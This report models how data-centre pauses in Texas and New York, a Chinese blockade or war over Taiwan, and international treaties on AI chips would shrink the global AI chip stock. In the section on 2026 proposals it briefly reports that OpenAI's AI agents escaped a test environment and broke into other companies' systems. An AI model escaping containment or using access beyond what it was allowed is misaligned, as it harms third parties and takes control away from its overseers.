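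The order had two likely exemptions, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026): about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and sites that run entirely on their own generators. Abbott closed much of the second exemption on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, which need air permits for gas generators and stormwater permits for construction. About half of Texas's planned capacity would generate its own power, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Campaigners found that some construction permits still went through, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

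Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, and the environmental regulator resumed its reviews two weeks later. It soon issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause appears to have continued, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the legislature, whose session ends on 31 May, passes protections for residents.

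The 474 GW of connection requests that Abbott cited is far more than the pause could delay. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302 GW of demand, from its study. It put 204 projects, with 66 GW, in the group that needed no further study. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites a Modo Energy analysis that finds 25 GW under construction in Texas, 4.6 GW with permits and another 90 GW at an early stage. The 474 GW is 16 times the capacity that has permits or is under construction.

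### New York, local bans and Congress

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order on 14 July 2026 that stops state permits for data centres of 50 MW or more, except where the application was already complete. Her office expects the pause to last up to a year, but the order has no such limit, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that in May more than 12 GW of large power users, including data centres, were waiting for a connection to the state's grid. Maine's legislature passed a stricter freeze earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have stopped data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027, according to Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*.

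Most restrictions are local. More than 100 municipalities had adopted or considered a moratorium by July. In November voters decided 41 local measures, and supporters of limits won at least 36 by Cleanview's count. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67 per cent supported a measure aimed at Meta's planned 1.4 GW campus. The measures directly affect only 1.6 to 1.9 GW among projects of known size, though they may discourage officials elsewhere from approving new sites.

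Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict data centres, but Mondaq saw no widespread support for passing them. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump supports data centres and can veto any bill. Analysts expect gridlock, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

### Cancelled, delayed and speculative projects

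Local opposition has stopped many more projects than statewide moratoria have. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts 75 projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same group's count for the second quarter. The table compares these counts with estimates from other datasets.

| Dataset | Period | Projects affected | Main cause |
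|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 blocked or delayed, worth $130 billion | Local opposition |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed, worth $68 billion | Local opposition |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | $260 billion cancelled | Local opposition |
| Sightline Climate | Due to open in 2026 | 30–50% of 140 projects expected to be late or cancelled | Lack of power and electrical equipment; opposition |
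| Rystad Energy | Due in 2027–2030 | About 3 GW expected to be late | A new Texas permit pause until September 2027 |

*Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) cites Heatmap Pro's total of more than $260 billion and reports that half of it fell in the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives $64 billion for that quarter, about half of Heatmap Pro's quarterly figure. Only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment, so any total in dollars is uncertain.

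Cleanview's *Voters Will Soon Decide the Fate of America’s Trillion Dollar AI Buildout* values 67.4 GW of planned data centres at over $2 trillion, or about $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $260 billion corresponds to about 9 GW, just over 2 per cent of planned US capacity. The share would be larger if some announced investments exclude the cost of chips.

The 140 data centre projects tracked by Sightline Climate total 16 GW, but only about 5 GW was under construction when Sims (2026) reported on them in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*. A data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so many of the projects would have been late even without opposition. The firm was tracking only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Future of Energy*.

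None of these datasets separately counts projects that lack funding, but Rystad Energy's forecast gives an idea of how many are speculative. Developers have announced 300 GW for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad Energy expects 121 GW to open, largely because it gives speculative projects little or no weight. It expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, about 23 GW compared with 3 GW for the new Texas pause.

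### An upper bound on the loss

Texas and New York have about 100 GW of planned data centre capacity, if every large power user waiting in New York is a data centre. That is 26 per cent of the roughly 390 GW that Cleanview's figures imply for the United States. Nine states, including these two, have a current or incoming governor who has imposed or promised a pause, and together they hold 41 per cent of the US total.

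Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 per cent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022. If it has the same share of planned AI data centres, the pauses in Texas and New York would cover 19 per cent of the world's planned capacity, and pauses in all nine states would cover 30 per cent. These figures leave out the remaining limits in Europe and Singapore, which affect far less capacity.

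The next table shows how far the operating stock would fall below its baseline if these shares of new capacity failed to open for one year, assuming the baseline grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Most of the loss would appear a year or two after a pause began, because builders would first finish the sites they had already started.

| What fails to open for a year | Share of the world's new capacity | Shortfall in the operating stock | Delay |
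|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity in Texas and New York, with none moving | 19% | 11% | 7 weeks |
| Planned capacity in all nine states, with none moving | 30% | 18% | 2.5 months |
| Planned capacity in all nine states, with half moving | 15% | 9% | 5 weeks |
| All US capacity that Rystad Energy expects and that still needs approval | 12% | 7% | 4 weeks |

The second row is the upper bound for a one-year pause. If the nine states never allowed these projects and none moved, the shortfall would approach 30 per cent, a delay of about four and a half months. But the governors have promised pauses only until new rules are ready. The last row is more realistic than the first two because it excludes speculative projects and those that already have approval.

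Rystad Energy's own estimate is lower still. If the Texas pauses last a year longer than it expects, US data centres would have a capacity of 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a shortfall of 4 per cent. Most of the delayed capacity would open by the end of 2030. If the stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a 4 per cent shortfall sets it back by just over two weeks. In Rystad Energy's forecast, US data centre capacity is growing by only about 25 GW a year by then, so the 7 GW shortfall is a delay of more than three months.

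### Where the blocked projects go

The 2026 pauses do not appear to have stopped data centre construction nationally. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to record when developers lay foundations and erect steel. Developers started 8.4 GW in the third quarter, 28 per cent less than in the second. In October, while both Texas pauses were in force, they started 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly figure on record. The largest project was a 720 MW building for Anthropic in West Virginia, but developers also started a 450 MW building in Abilene, Texas.

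These starts don't prove that projects moved, because developers had chosen most of the sites long before. So far, the only direct evidence from 2026 is predictions. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment to other states. Around the time of the November elections, Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia, but this was too soon to have been a response to the elections. Data Centre & Network News' *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (2026) reports new plans in Utah, New Mexico and West Virginia, but few of those projects are under active development.

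Moving also takes time and money. A developer who gives up a site has to find land and power elsewhere and may have to start again in another queue for a grid connection. From January 2027, Virginia will require large power users to make 14-year commitments and post up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus. Some companies have fewer alternatives than others. All of OpenAI's planned data centres are in states whose incoming governors supported a pause, so OpenAI could lose months even if the world's stock of operating AI chips hardly changed.

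Relocation also depends on other places having spare power. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 GW short of electricity through 2028, according to Infobae. A rough calculation gives a similar gap. If the stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year and power per H100e falls by a quarter each year, as it did in OpenAI's fleet, the world's AI chips will need about 145 GW of additional power over 2027 and 2028. The American share would be about 105 GW, but Rystad Energy expects only 72 GW of new US data centres of all kinds in those years. The gap of 33 GW is about 11 times the capacity that Rystad Energy expects a new Texas pause to delay. Unless other countries take a larger share or chip efficiency improves faster, the operating stock will fall below the baseline even without another moratorium.

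## The loss of Taiwan's chip output

A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would stop most AI chips from reaching anyone, unlike a moratorium, which leaves finished chips in warehouses. China claims the self-governing island, and Chinese leaders have repeatedly declined to rule out force, according to Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*. Past disasters are little help in estimating the loss, because the worst of them closed TSMC's fabs for about a week. A scenario has to start from what the rest of the world could make without Taiwan.

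### What comes from Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors range from 62 to 97 per cent. The lowest, from a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics study that appeared in Insurance Journal, measures factory capacity in 2024, whether or not AI companies could use it. Akimitsu gives 92 per cent, but the figure comes from a 2021 source. In January 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said 97 per cent, slightly more than the industry's own estimates, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

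For AI chips, the high figures are more accurate. Taipei Times (2026) cites a report that nearly all AI computing power depends on a single foundry in Taiwan. The main exception is China's domestic production. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is under 3 per cent of world sales, measured in H100 equivalents.

TSMC also does roughly 90 per cent of advanced packaging, by Akimitsu's count. Webull reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects TSMC to keep only a little over 40 per cent of that market, but this forecast probably covers many kinds of packaging that AI chips don't use. Even the first Nvidia AI chip made in the United States, which Jensen Huang celebrated at TSMC's Arizona plant in October 2025, had to go to Taiwan for packaging. AllMind AI's *AI's next bottleneck* reports that TSMC sends all its chips there for this step.

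It is harder to tell where servers are made. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, is Nvidia's largest server maker, according to The Telegraph India's *China flexes military presence near Taiwan*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 Taiwanese partners in the supply chain of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and lists five Taiwanese firms involved in AMD's rival Helios. But these figures count companies, some of which also assemble servers in other countries. Losing Taiwan's server plants would disrupt supply for months, compared with years for its fabs and packaging lines.

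### What plants elsewhere could make

TSMC's first Arizona fab reached high-volume production in late 2024, and the company planned six fabs and two packaging plants there, according to Michigan Public (2025). It has since agreed to buy land for at least five more plants. The Arizona fab is a generation behind those in Taiwan, where the government unofficially requires TSMC to introduce its newest technology. Until 2027, Arizona will lack the 3 nm lines that the newest AI chips need. Semafor reports that TSMC has brought forward its next Arizona plant and will make more advanced chips in Japan than it first planned.

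Packaging will take longer to move. TSMC recently began building a packaging plant in Arizona (Pollard and Brown, 2026, *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*). If the plant takes two to four years, as CNAS estimates for additional fabs, it will open between 2028 and 2030. Until then, the main alternatives outside Taiwan are Amkor and Intel. Intel packages chips for Amazon and Cisco, and Elon Musk has chosen it for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI.

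South Korea has Samsung's advanced fabs and makes most of the world's HBM. Samsung is also building a plant in Texas, with Tesla as its first customer. But Samsung can't quickly start making chips designed for TSMC. A war could also interrupt the supply of Korean memory, since Bloomberg Economics assumes it would disrupt ports in South Korea and Japan.

Predictions of the American share of chipmaking vary widely. President Trump expects half of the business by 2029, the Semiconductor Industry Association estimates at least 28 per cent of advanced capacity, and the trade association SEMI expects 10 per cent of all chip production in 2030. The last two can both be right because most chips are not advanced. Trump's figure looks unattainable. The Council on Foreign Relations points to shortages of labour and water, and the Stimson Center, another think tank, expects Taiwan to keep making most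 advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

US officials briefed American chip executives on the danger in classified sessions in 2021 and 2023, but few companies ordered chips from American fabs, which cost over 25 per cent more. Bill Wiseman of the consulting firm McKinsey told Mickle that executives expect a disaster in Taiwan to ruin their competitors too. A company that pays extra for American chips loses sales every year and gains nothing if the disaster never comes. Meanwhile, Nvidia plans to spend $150 billion a year in Taiwan, at least ten times as much as it spent five years ago.

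Without Taiwan, the world in early 2028 would have China's domestic chips, perhaps 3 per cent of the total, plus whatever Amkor, Intel and Samsung could finish from processors made in Arizona, Texas and South Korea. A reasonable guess is that these two sources together would equal 10 per cent of earlier sales, though 5 or 20 per cent would be defensible.

### A quarantine, a full blockade and a war

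China might begin with a customs quarantine. Bloomberg Economics describes one in which the Chinese coast guard inspects ships and planes bound for Taiwan and stops only some of them. If fuel and materials got in but chips couldn't get out, TSMC's fabs would keep working and the finished chips would pile up until the quarantine ended.

A full blockade would also stop fuel and materials from reaching Taiwan, so the fabs would shut down. Bloomberg Economics expects that idle fabs could need months to restart after the blockade ended. It thinks other countries would break a full blockade, or China would lift it, in much less than a year.

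The table assumes that either action starts on 1 January 2028 and cuts AI chip sales to 10 per cent of their December level for six months. The baseline grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. After the full blockade, TSMC needs three more months to return to its old output.

| | Shortfall after six months | After three years, if growth resumes from the old level | After three years, if sales return to the baseline |
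|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, with the backlog delivered at the end | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| Full blockade | 34% | 49% | 5% |

After six months, buyers could not tell from their deliveries whether Taiwan was under quarantine or its fabs had shut down. The outcomes differ later because the fabs keep running under a quarantine. A quarantine causes no long-run delay if TSMC keeps adding machines on schedule, but a delay of more than five months if its output stays at the December level. Lithography machines come by ship or plane from the Netherlands, so China could stop TSMC's expansion without affecting its current production.

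In a war, bombing could destroy the fabs or leave them without power, staff or supplies long after the fighting ended. Bloomberg Economics considers a few months of fighting plausible, but chip output would depend more on the state of the plants afterwards than on the length of the war.

### How a fab can stop without being hit

A blockaded fab stops when the first of its essential supplies runs out, because it can't get replacements from elsewhere. Electricity is probably the most vulnerable of these supplies. Taiwan imports most of its energy, about 35 per cent of it as liquefied natural gas, according to Mint's *The Iran war puts a spotlight on Taiwan risk*. Idle coal plants helped Taiwan through the Hormuz crisis of 2026, and it had at least three months of oil, but coal also arrives by sea, so a blockade could cut it off too. The government could keep TSMC running longer by cutting power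 to homes and offices first, but how much longer depends on gas stocks and on how much people would tolerate.

Fabs also need gases and chemicals. Nearly all their machines come from abroad, and many need spare parts and help from the maker's engineers. China could launch cyberattacks or cut the undersea cables that carry data to and from Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics expects cyberattacks on utilities in a war and thinks engineers may not want to work under siege.

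The location of Taiwan's chip industry adds to the risk. Much of it is in Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to an amphibious landing, and many military targets on the island are close to industrial areas. The forum post *Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan* does not settle whether fabs would survive an invasion or whether Taiwan could get its chip engineers out in time.

China would gain little by capturing the fabs intact. The fabs would still need foreign parts, and TSMC's advantage lies partly in what a small number of its engineers know, as *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out. The essay doubts that China could win these engineers' cooperation. An occupied fab might therefore produce hardly any more chips than a destroyed one.

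### Estimates of the damage

Most published studies measure lost GDP rather than lost chips.

| Estimate | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | Well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Semiconductor Industry Association and McKinsey, 2022 | No chips from Taiwan | GDP falls 11% in the US and 16% in China |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | One-year blockade | GDP falls 5.3% worldwide, 3.2% in the US and 8.9% in China |
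| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | One-year war | World GDP falls 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |

Rhodium Group estimated how much economic activity a blockade of Taiwan would put at risk, not counting any international response or knock-on effects. It called the estimate conservative and partial. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* quotes Rhodium's warning that crucial data on chip supply chains are not public.

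After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Semiconductor Industry Association hired McKinsey to write a report, which Mickle describes. McKinsey estimated a far larger American loss than Bloomberg Economics later did, but the report was confidential, so outsiders can't check how McKinsey reached its figures. The association's members stood to gain from subsidies that Congress was considering at the time, though keeping the report secret would be unusual if it was meant for lobbying.

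Bloomberg Economics assumes that losing Taiwan removes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. Factories that use these chips then cut output in proportion. In its blockade scenario, output of advanced electronics falls 60 per cent and output of cars and home electronics falls 30 per cent. In its war scenario, Chinese export controls and blocked shipping raise these losses to 75 and 65 per cent outside China. Bloomberg uses input-output tables to estimate the resulting losses in other industries, such as metals, and separate models to add the effects of tariffs, closed ports and falling markets.

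Industries that use chips directly make up only 5.3 per cent of world output, so AI chip sales could fall by 90 per cent while the world economy shrank by about 5 per cent. Bloomberg's 62 per cent figure is the closest thing in these studies to a chip count, but it is too low for AI chips because Samsung's and Intel's fabs can't start making TSMC's designs at short notice.

The studies also disagree on how long chip inventories would last. McKinsey found that many large American technology companies had enough chips for several months, while Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks. How long they last matters less for AI than for cars or phones, because a data centre can keep running the chips it already has, while a carmaker without chips stops producing.

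A crisis would also reduce demand. CSIS's *Scared Strait* predicts that financial markets would react before the real economy. AI companies that rely on investors to pay for chips could lose their funding before their last deliveries arrived. Lower demand would hardly reduce sales while supply was only a tenth of its usual level, but it could slow the building of new fabs elsewhere.

Writing on AI seldom fills the gap. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises AI forecasts for mostly ignoring a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. It cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second estimate is hard to believe because 38 per cent of the most advanced logic capacity, and over two thirds of less advanced logic capacity,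 is outside Taiwan.

### How likely forecasters think it is

Forecasts of nearly the same event can differ by a factor of ten. In November 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) showed a consensus forecast of a 1 per cent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. A month later bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a blockade by June 2026 at 10 per cent, down from 24 per cent in October, according to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025). No blockade came, which was the most likely outcome under both forecasts.

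Real-money markets tend to overprice unlikely events. Someone who bets against an event priced at 10 per cent ties up $90 for months to win $10, so few people bother to push the price down. Others may bet on the event to insure their shares in chip companies. The RAND figure is therefore probably closer to the true risk over that half-year, although 1 per cent is about as low as such forecasts usually go.

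On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) fell from 20 per cent in July 2025 to 10 per cent by November for an invasion before 2028. The forecast for *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (Metaculus, 2023) did not change over about the same period. The blockade question had only 90 forecasters (the invasion question had 886), and many of them had probably not looked at it again.

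The table converts the forecasts to yearly rates, including a Polymarket price from The Sharp Take's *Will China Invade Taiwan?* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | 1% | 2% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |
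| Polymarket | December 2025 | Blockade by June 2026 | 10% | 19% |
| Polymarket | April 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 7.5% | 11% |

Many analysts expect less danger in 2027 and more afterwards, which a constant yearly rate does not capture. The latest unclassified American intelligence assessment found no current Chinese plan to invade in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. In October 2026 Reuters reported that US officials thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely. *Chances of Chinese Attack on Taiwan in the Near Term* (Strom, 2026) quotes the reasons, which are that an anti-corruption campaign has delayed military preparations and that Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. Babel, citing the same report, adds that China might use force in 2028 or later if the present governing party stays in power. ICDS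 (2026), an Estonian think tank, also argues that China's forces are not ready, because they have not yet adopted the joint training that a blockade or landing requires.

A reasonable working estimate for the chance of an invasion or full blockade of Taiwan is 5 per cent a year from 2028, or 23 per cent over five years, but there is no record of past Taiwan wars to test this against. The estimate includes short blockades in which few chips would be lost, so the chance of losing the fabs for years is lower.

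### A three-year run

Suppose that a war on 1 January 2028 cuts AI chip sales to 10 per cent of their prewar level, and that sales then recover linearly to that level over three years as plants elsewhere, or repaired ones in Taiwan, replace the lost output. With baseline growth of 2.5 times a year, the world would have about 133 million H100e when the war began, and sales would be running at 121 million H100e a year.

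If sales restart at a fraction a of their old level and take T years to recover, they average (1 + a)/2 of that level. The stock then grows by a factor of

1 + gT(1 + a)/2

where g is 0.916, as in the arithmetic of a halt. With a = 0.1 and T = 3, the factor is 2.5, so the stock reaches 333 million H100e at the end of 2030. The baseline has by then reached 2.1 billion. The shortfall is 84 per cent and the delay is two years, because the stock took three years to grow as much as it would have grown in one.

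The baseline of 2.1 billion H100e in 2030 is doubtful, since Europe 2031's forecast implies only about 1.4 billion in 2031. If the baseline starts from slightly lower sales and grows 2.2 times in 2028, 1.9 times in 2029 and 1.6 times in 2030, it reaches about 890 million, which is in line with that forecast. The same war then leaves 305 million H100e in 2030. The shortfall drops to 66 per cent, but the delay is still almost two years. The delay is the better number to quote for this scenario because it hardly depends on the baseline.

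The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the result at the end of the recovery.

| Assumption | Stock (million H100e) | Shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 333 | 84% | 24 months |
| Baseline growth slows to 1.6 times a year | 305 | 66% | 23 months |
| Sales fall to zero before they recover | 315 | 85% | 25 months |
| Sales fall only to 50% | 406 | 80% | 21 months |
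| Recovery takes 20 months | 244 | 60% | 12 months |
| Recovery takes five years | 466 | 96% | 44 months |
| Sales climb to the baseline, not the old level | 1,555 | 25% | 4 months |

As with a six-month halt, the recovery matters far more than the initial fall. But for the last row to hold, the rest of the world would have to be selling 15.6 times as many chips a year by the end of 2030, measured in H100e, as the whole world, including Taiwan, sold just before the war. No plan for Arizona, Japan or South Korea comes close to that rate.

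The main run also ends before the stock's delay reaches its full length. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year from 2031, they remain three years behind the baseline, and the stock's delay rises from two years towards three. Retirements could increase the shortfall. If every chip lasted exactly three years, everything delivered before the war would be gone by the end of 2030, and the shortfall would be 90 per cent. But owners would probably keep old chips running, since they couldn't buy new ones.

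### Whether three years is realistic

A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, so a three-year recovery has to rely mainly on plants that already exist or are under construction. Better chip designs would help, because at Dean's rate of improvement, 1.35 times a year, chipmakers could match the old level of sales after three years with only 41 per cent of the old wafer area.

If AI chips used half of the world's advanced wafers before the war, AI companies would need about 20 per cent of the old world capacity by the end of 2030. That is roughly half of the 38 per cent that Bloomberg Economics counts outside Taiwan, so they could get it without new fabs if designers had moved their chips to Samsung's and Intel's processes by then. But some of Dean's improvement factor of 1.35 comes from newer manufacturing processes, which Taiwan would have introduced first. With no improvement, AI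 companies would need half of the old capacity when only 38 per cent is left, and the recovery would have to wait for new fabs.

Packaging capacity would have to grow by more. Firms other than TSMC own 10 per cent of it, and they would have to quadruple their output to package 41 per cent of the old wafer area. That would take two years at the pace of TSMC's CoWoS expansion from 2023 to 2025. But competitors would have to match this pace without TSMC's engineers, and Taiwan's ASE might have lost its plants on the island. Three years is therefore a plausible estimate for reaching that output, though perhaps a slightly optimistic one.

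### If AI companies take most of what remains

AI companies could outbid phone and computer makers for the remaining advanced wafers, as they already do to some extent. The row in which sales fall only to 50 per cent shows how much this might help. If AI chips used half of all advanced wafers before the war, AI companies would need about two thirds of the capacity outside Taiwan to keep half of AI chip sales.

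The gain is largest at the start. After one year the shortfall is 39 per cent instead of 51, and the delay is about six months instead of nine. By the end of the third year the world has 22 per cent more AI chips than in the main run, but the delay is only three months shorter.

Even this gain depends on packaging the chips, and packaging would start near 10 per cent however much AI companies paid for wafers. Governments also might not always let AI companies outbid other buyers. Carmakers, hospitals and armies would need chips too, and a state at war would probably supply its army first.

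### Who would keep the lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that if China invaded Taiwan, AI development in Western countries would suffer far more than China's own. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* presents this as less certain, because China also gets much of its computing power from Taiwan, through imports and smuggling, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China.

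The West would certainly lose more chips than China, but it might not lose its lead. In the main run, the world still buys about 30 million H100e in 2028, when Huawei could make about one million from Chinese parts. In 2030, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million in an optimistic case, but world sales would be about 103 million, even though plants outside Taiwan would not yet have fully recovered. The United States would also start with most of the existing stock.

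This comparison would change if the war reached those other plants. Chinese cyberattacks on American fabs, or blocked ports in South Korea, could hold sales near 10 per cent for years, and Huawei's output in 2030 could then equal everyone else's. China seems to be preparing to manage without Taiwan. Its regulators are considering a rule that would bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having TSMC make their advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

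## An international limit on AI chips

Governments could also reduce the stock of AI chips on purpose, through an agreement that binds every large country. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted one, and in 2026 some heads of AI companies began talking openly about slowing down.

A slowdown can limit training runs, the use of existing chips, sales of new chips, or the capacity to make them. The first two change how chips are used without changing how many there are. A limit on sales reduces the projected stock from the day it takes effect. A limit on chip-making capacity reduces it more gradually, because existing fabs keep producing chips.

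### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that export controls cut off customers' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that year, and that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers.

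OpenAI's pause limited training runs, and the other measures limited use. There is no sign that either company ordered fewer chips as a result. A company that stops training can use its chips to serve customers instead, and while chips are scarce it has good reason to keep its place in the queue for new ones. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC's revenue rose 16 per cent and Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled. But these totals are weak evidence about any one company's orders, because other buyers would have taken whatever chips OpenAI gave up.

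On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nothing in the letter would change the number of chips. It calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Zvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI development may at some point become so fast that the world will need to slow it.

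IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in the United States, which could increase the operating stock of chips. It also wants the government to use its talks with China to draw up guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers more detailed options for American law, none of which limits how many chips a company may buy. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting option would require them to use at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable, though the project assumes the safety research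 would improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would. Other options would bar companies from using models less than nine months old in AI research, or cap the risk of catastrophe that each company may run. Auditors with the same access as employees would check compliance.

In Plan A, the international plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental work) from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, both governments know where all the chips are, so neither can secretly break the deal. Plan A slows research on algorithms but lets companies keep building data centres, so the stock of chips keeps growing. One commenter on the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of computing power heavily and let research on algorithms continue.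 The commenter guessed that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases but gave no calculation.

### A draft treaty

A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty led jointly by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Smaller runs of more than 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

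Owners could keep their existing chips, but they would have to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspectors. Each country would have 120 days to move and register these chips. Inspectors would check that owners used them only for permitted work, such as running existing models, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. The treaty would therefore preserve the existing stock, but the operating stock could fall sharply in the first months if there were too few inspectors.

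Factories could make new AI chips only under monitoring, which would cover every step from processors and HBM to finished servers. A factory without monitoring would have to stop production. If it took 120 days to set up monitoring everywhere, the stock would end up 26 per cent below the baseline, a delay of four months. The two leading governments could also limit yearly production to a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion". A scenario based on the treaty has to specify whether they use this optional limit.

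Two other clauses of the treaty would slow the growth of the stock even without a production limit. One bans research on faster AI chips and better ways of making them, and the other allows factories to buy chip-making machines only if both governments agree.

Verification is feasible largely because few companies make AI chips, a concentration the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also notes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspections could begin immediately but would require physical access to data centres. Chips that securely report their own location and use would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think these could take two to five years to develop.

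The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Existing chips | New production | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, domestic options | Limits on how companies use them | No limit | Auditors inside AI companies |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Both governments know where they are | Continues | Tracking of nearly all chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Owners keep them in monitored facilities | Only under monitoring, with an optional yearly limit | Inspectors, chip registers and intelligence agencies |

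### Caps and halts

Suppose that a limit begins on 1 January 2028, when the world has 133 million H100e and sales are running at 121 million a year. If sales stay at that rate, the stock after t years is 1 + gt times its starting size, while the baseline is e^(gt) times as large. The shortfall is

1 − (1 + gt)e^(−gt)

where g is again 0.916. After three years this comes to 76 per cent.

The next table adds a complete halt and two partial limits. The partial limits use Dean's estimate that better designs multiply the computing power of a given area of silicon by 1.35 each year. The rest of the baseline's growth then has to come from producing more silicon, with the area produced growing by a factor of about 1.85 each year.

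| Limit | Shortfall after one year | After two years | After three years | Stock after three years (million H100e) | Delay after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better chip designs | 9% | 26% | 43% | 1,190 | 7 months |
| No growth in chip-making capacity | 17% | 44% | 65% | 720 | 14 months |
| Sales held at the starting rate | 23% | 55% | 76% | 500 | 19 months |
| No sales | 60% | 84% | 94% | 133 | 36 months |

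A freeze on both designs and capacity would hold sales at the starting rate. The treaty's bans on chip research and its control of machine sales could therefore have the same effect as a cap if both governments refused every request for new machines. Even then, the stock would almost quadruple in three years. The war over Taiwan described in the previous section would leave fewer chips, about 333 million H100e.

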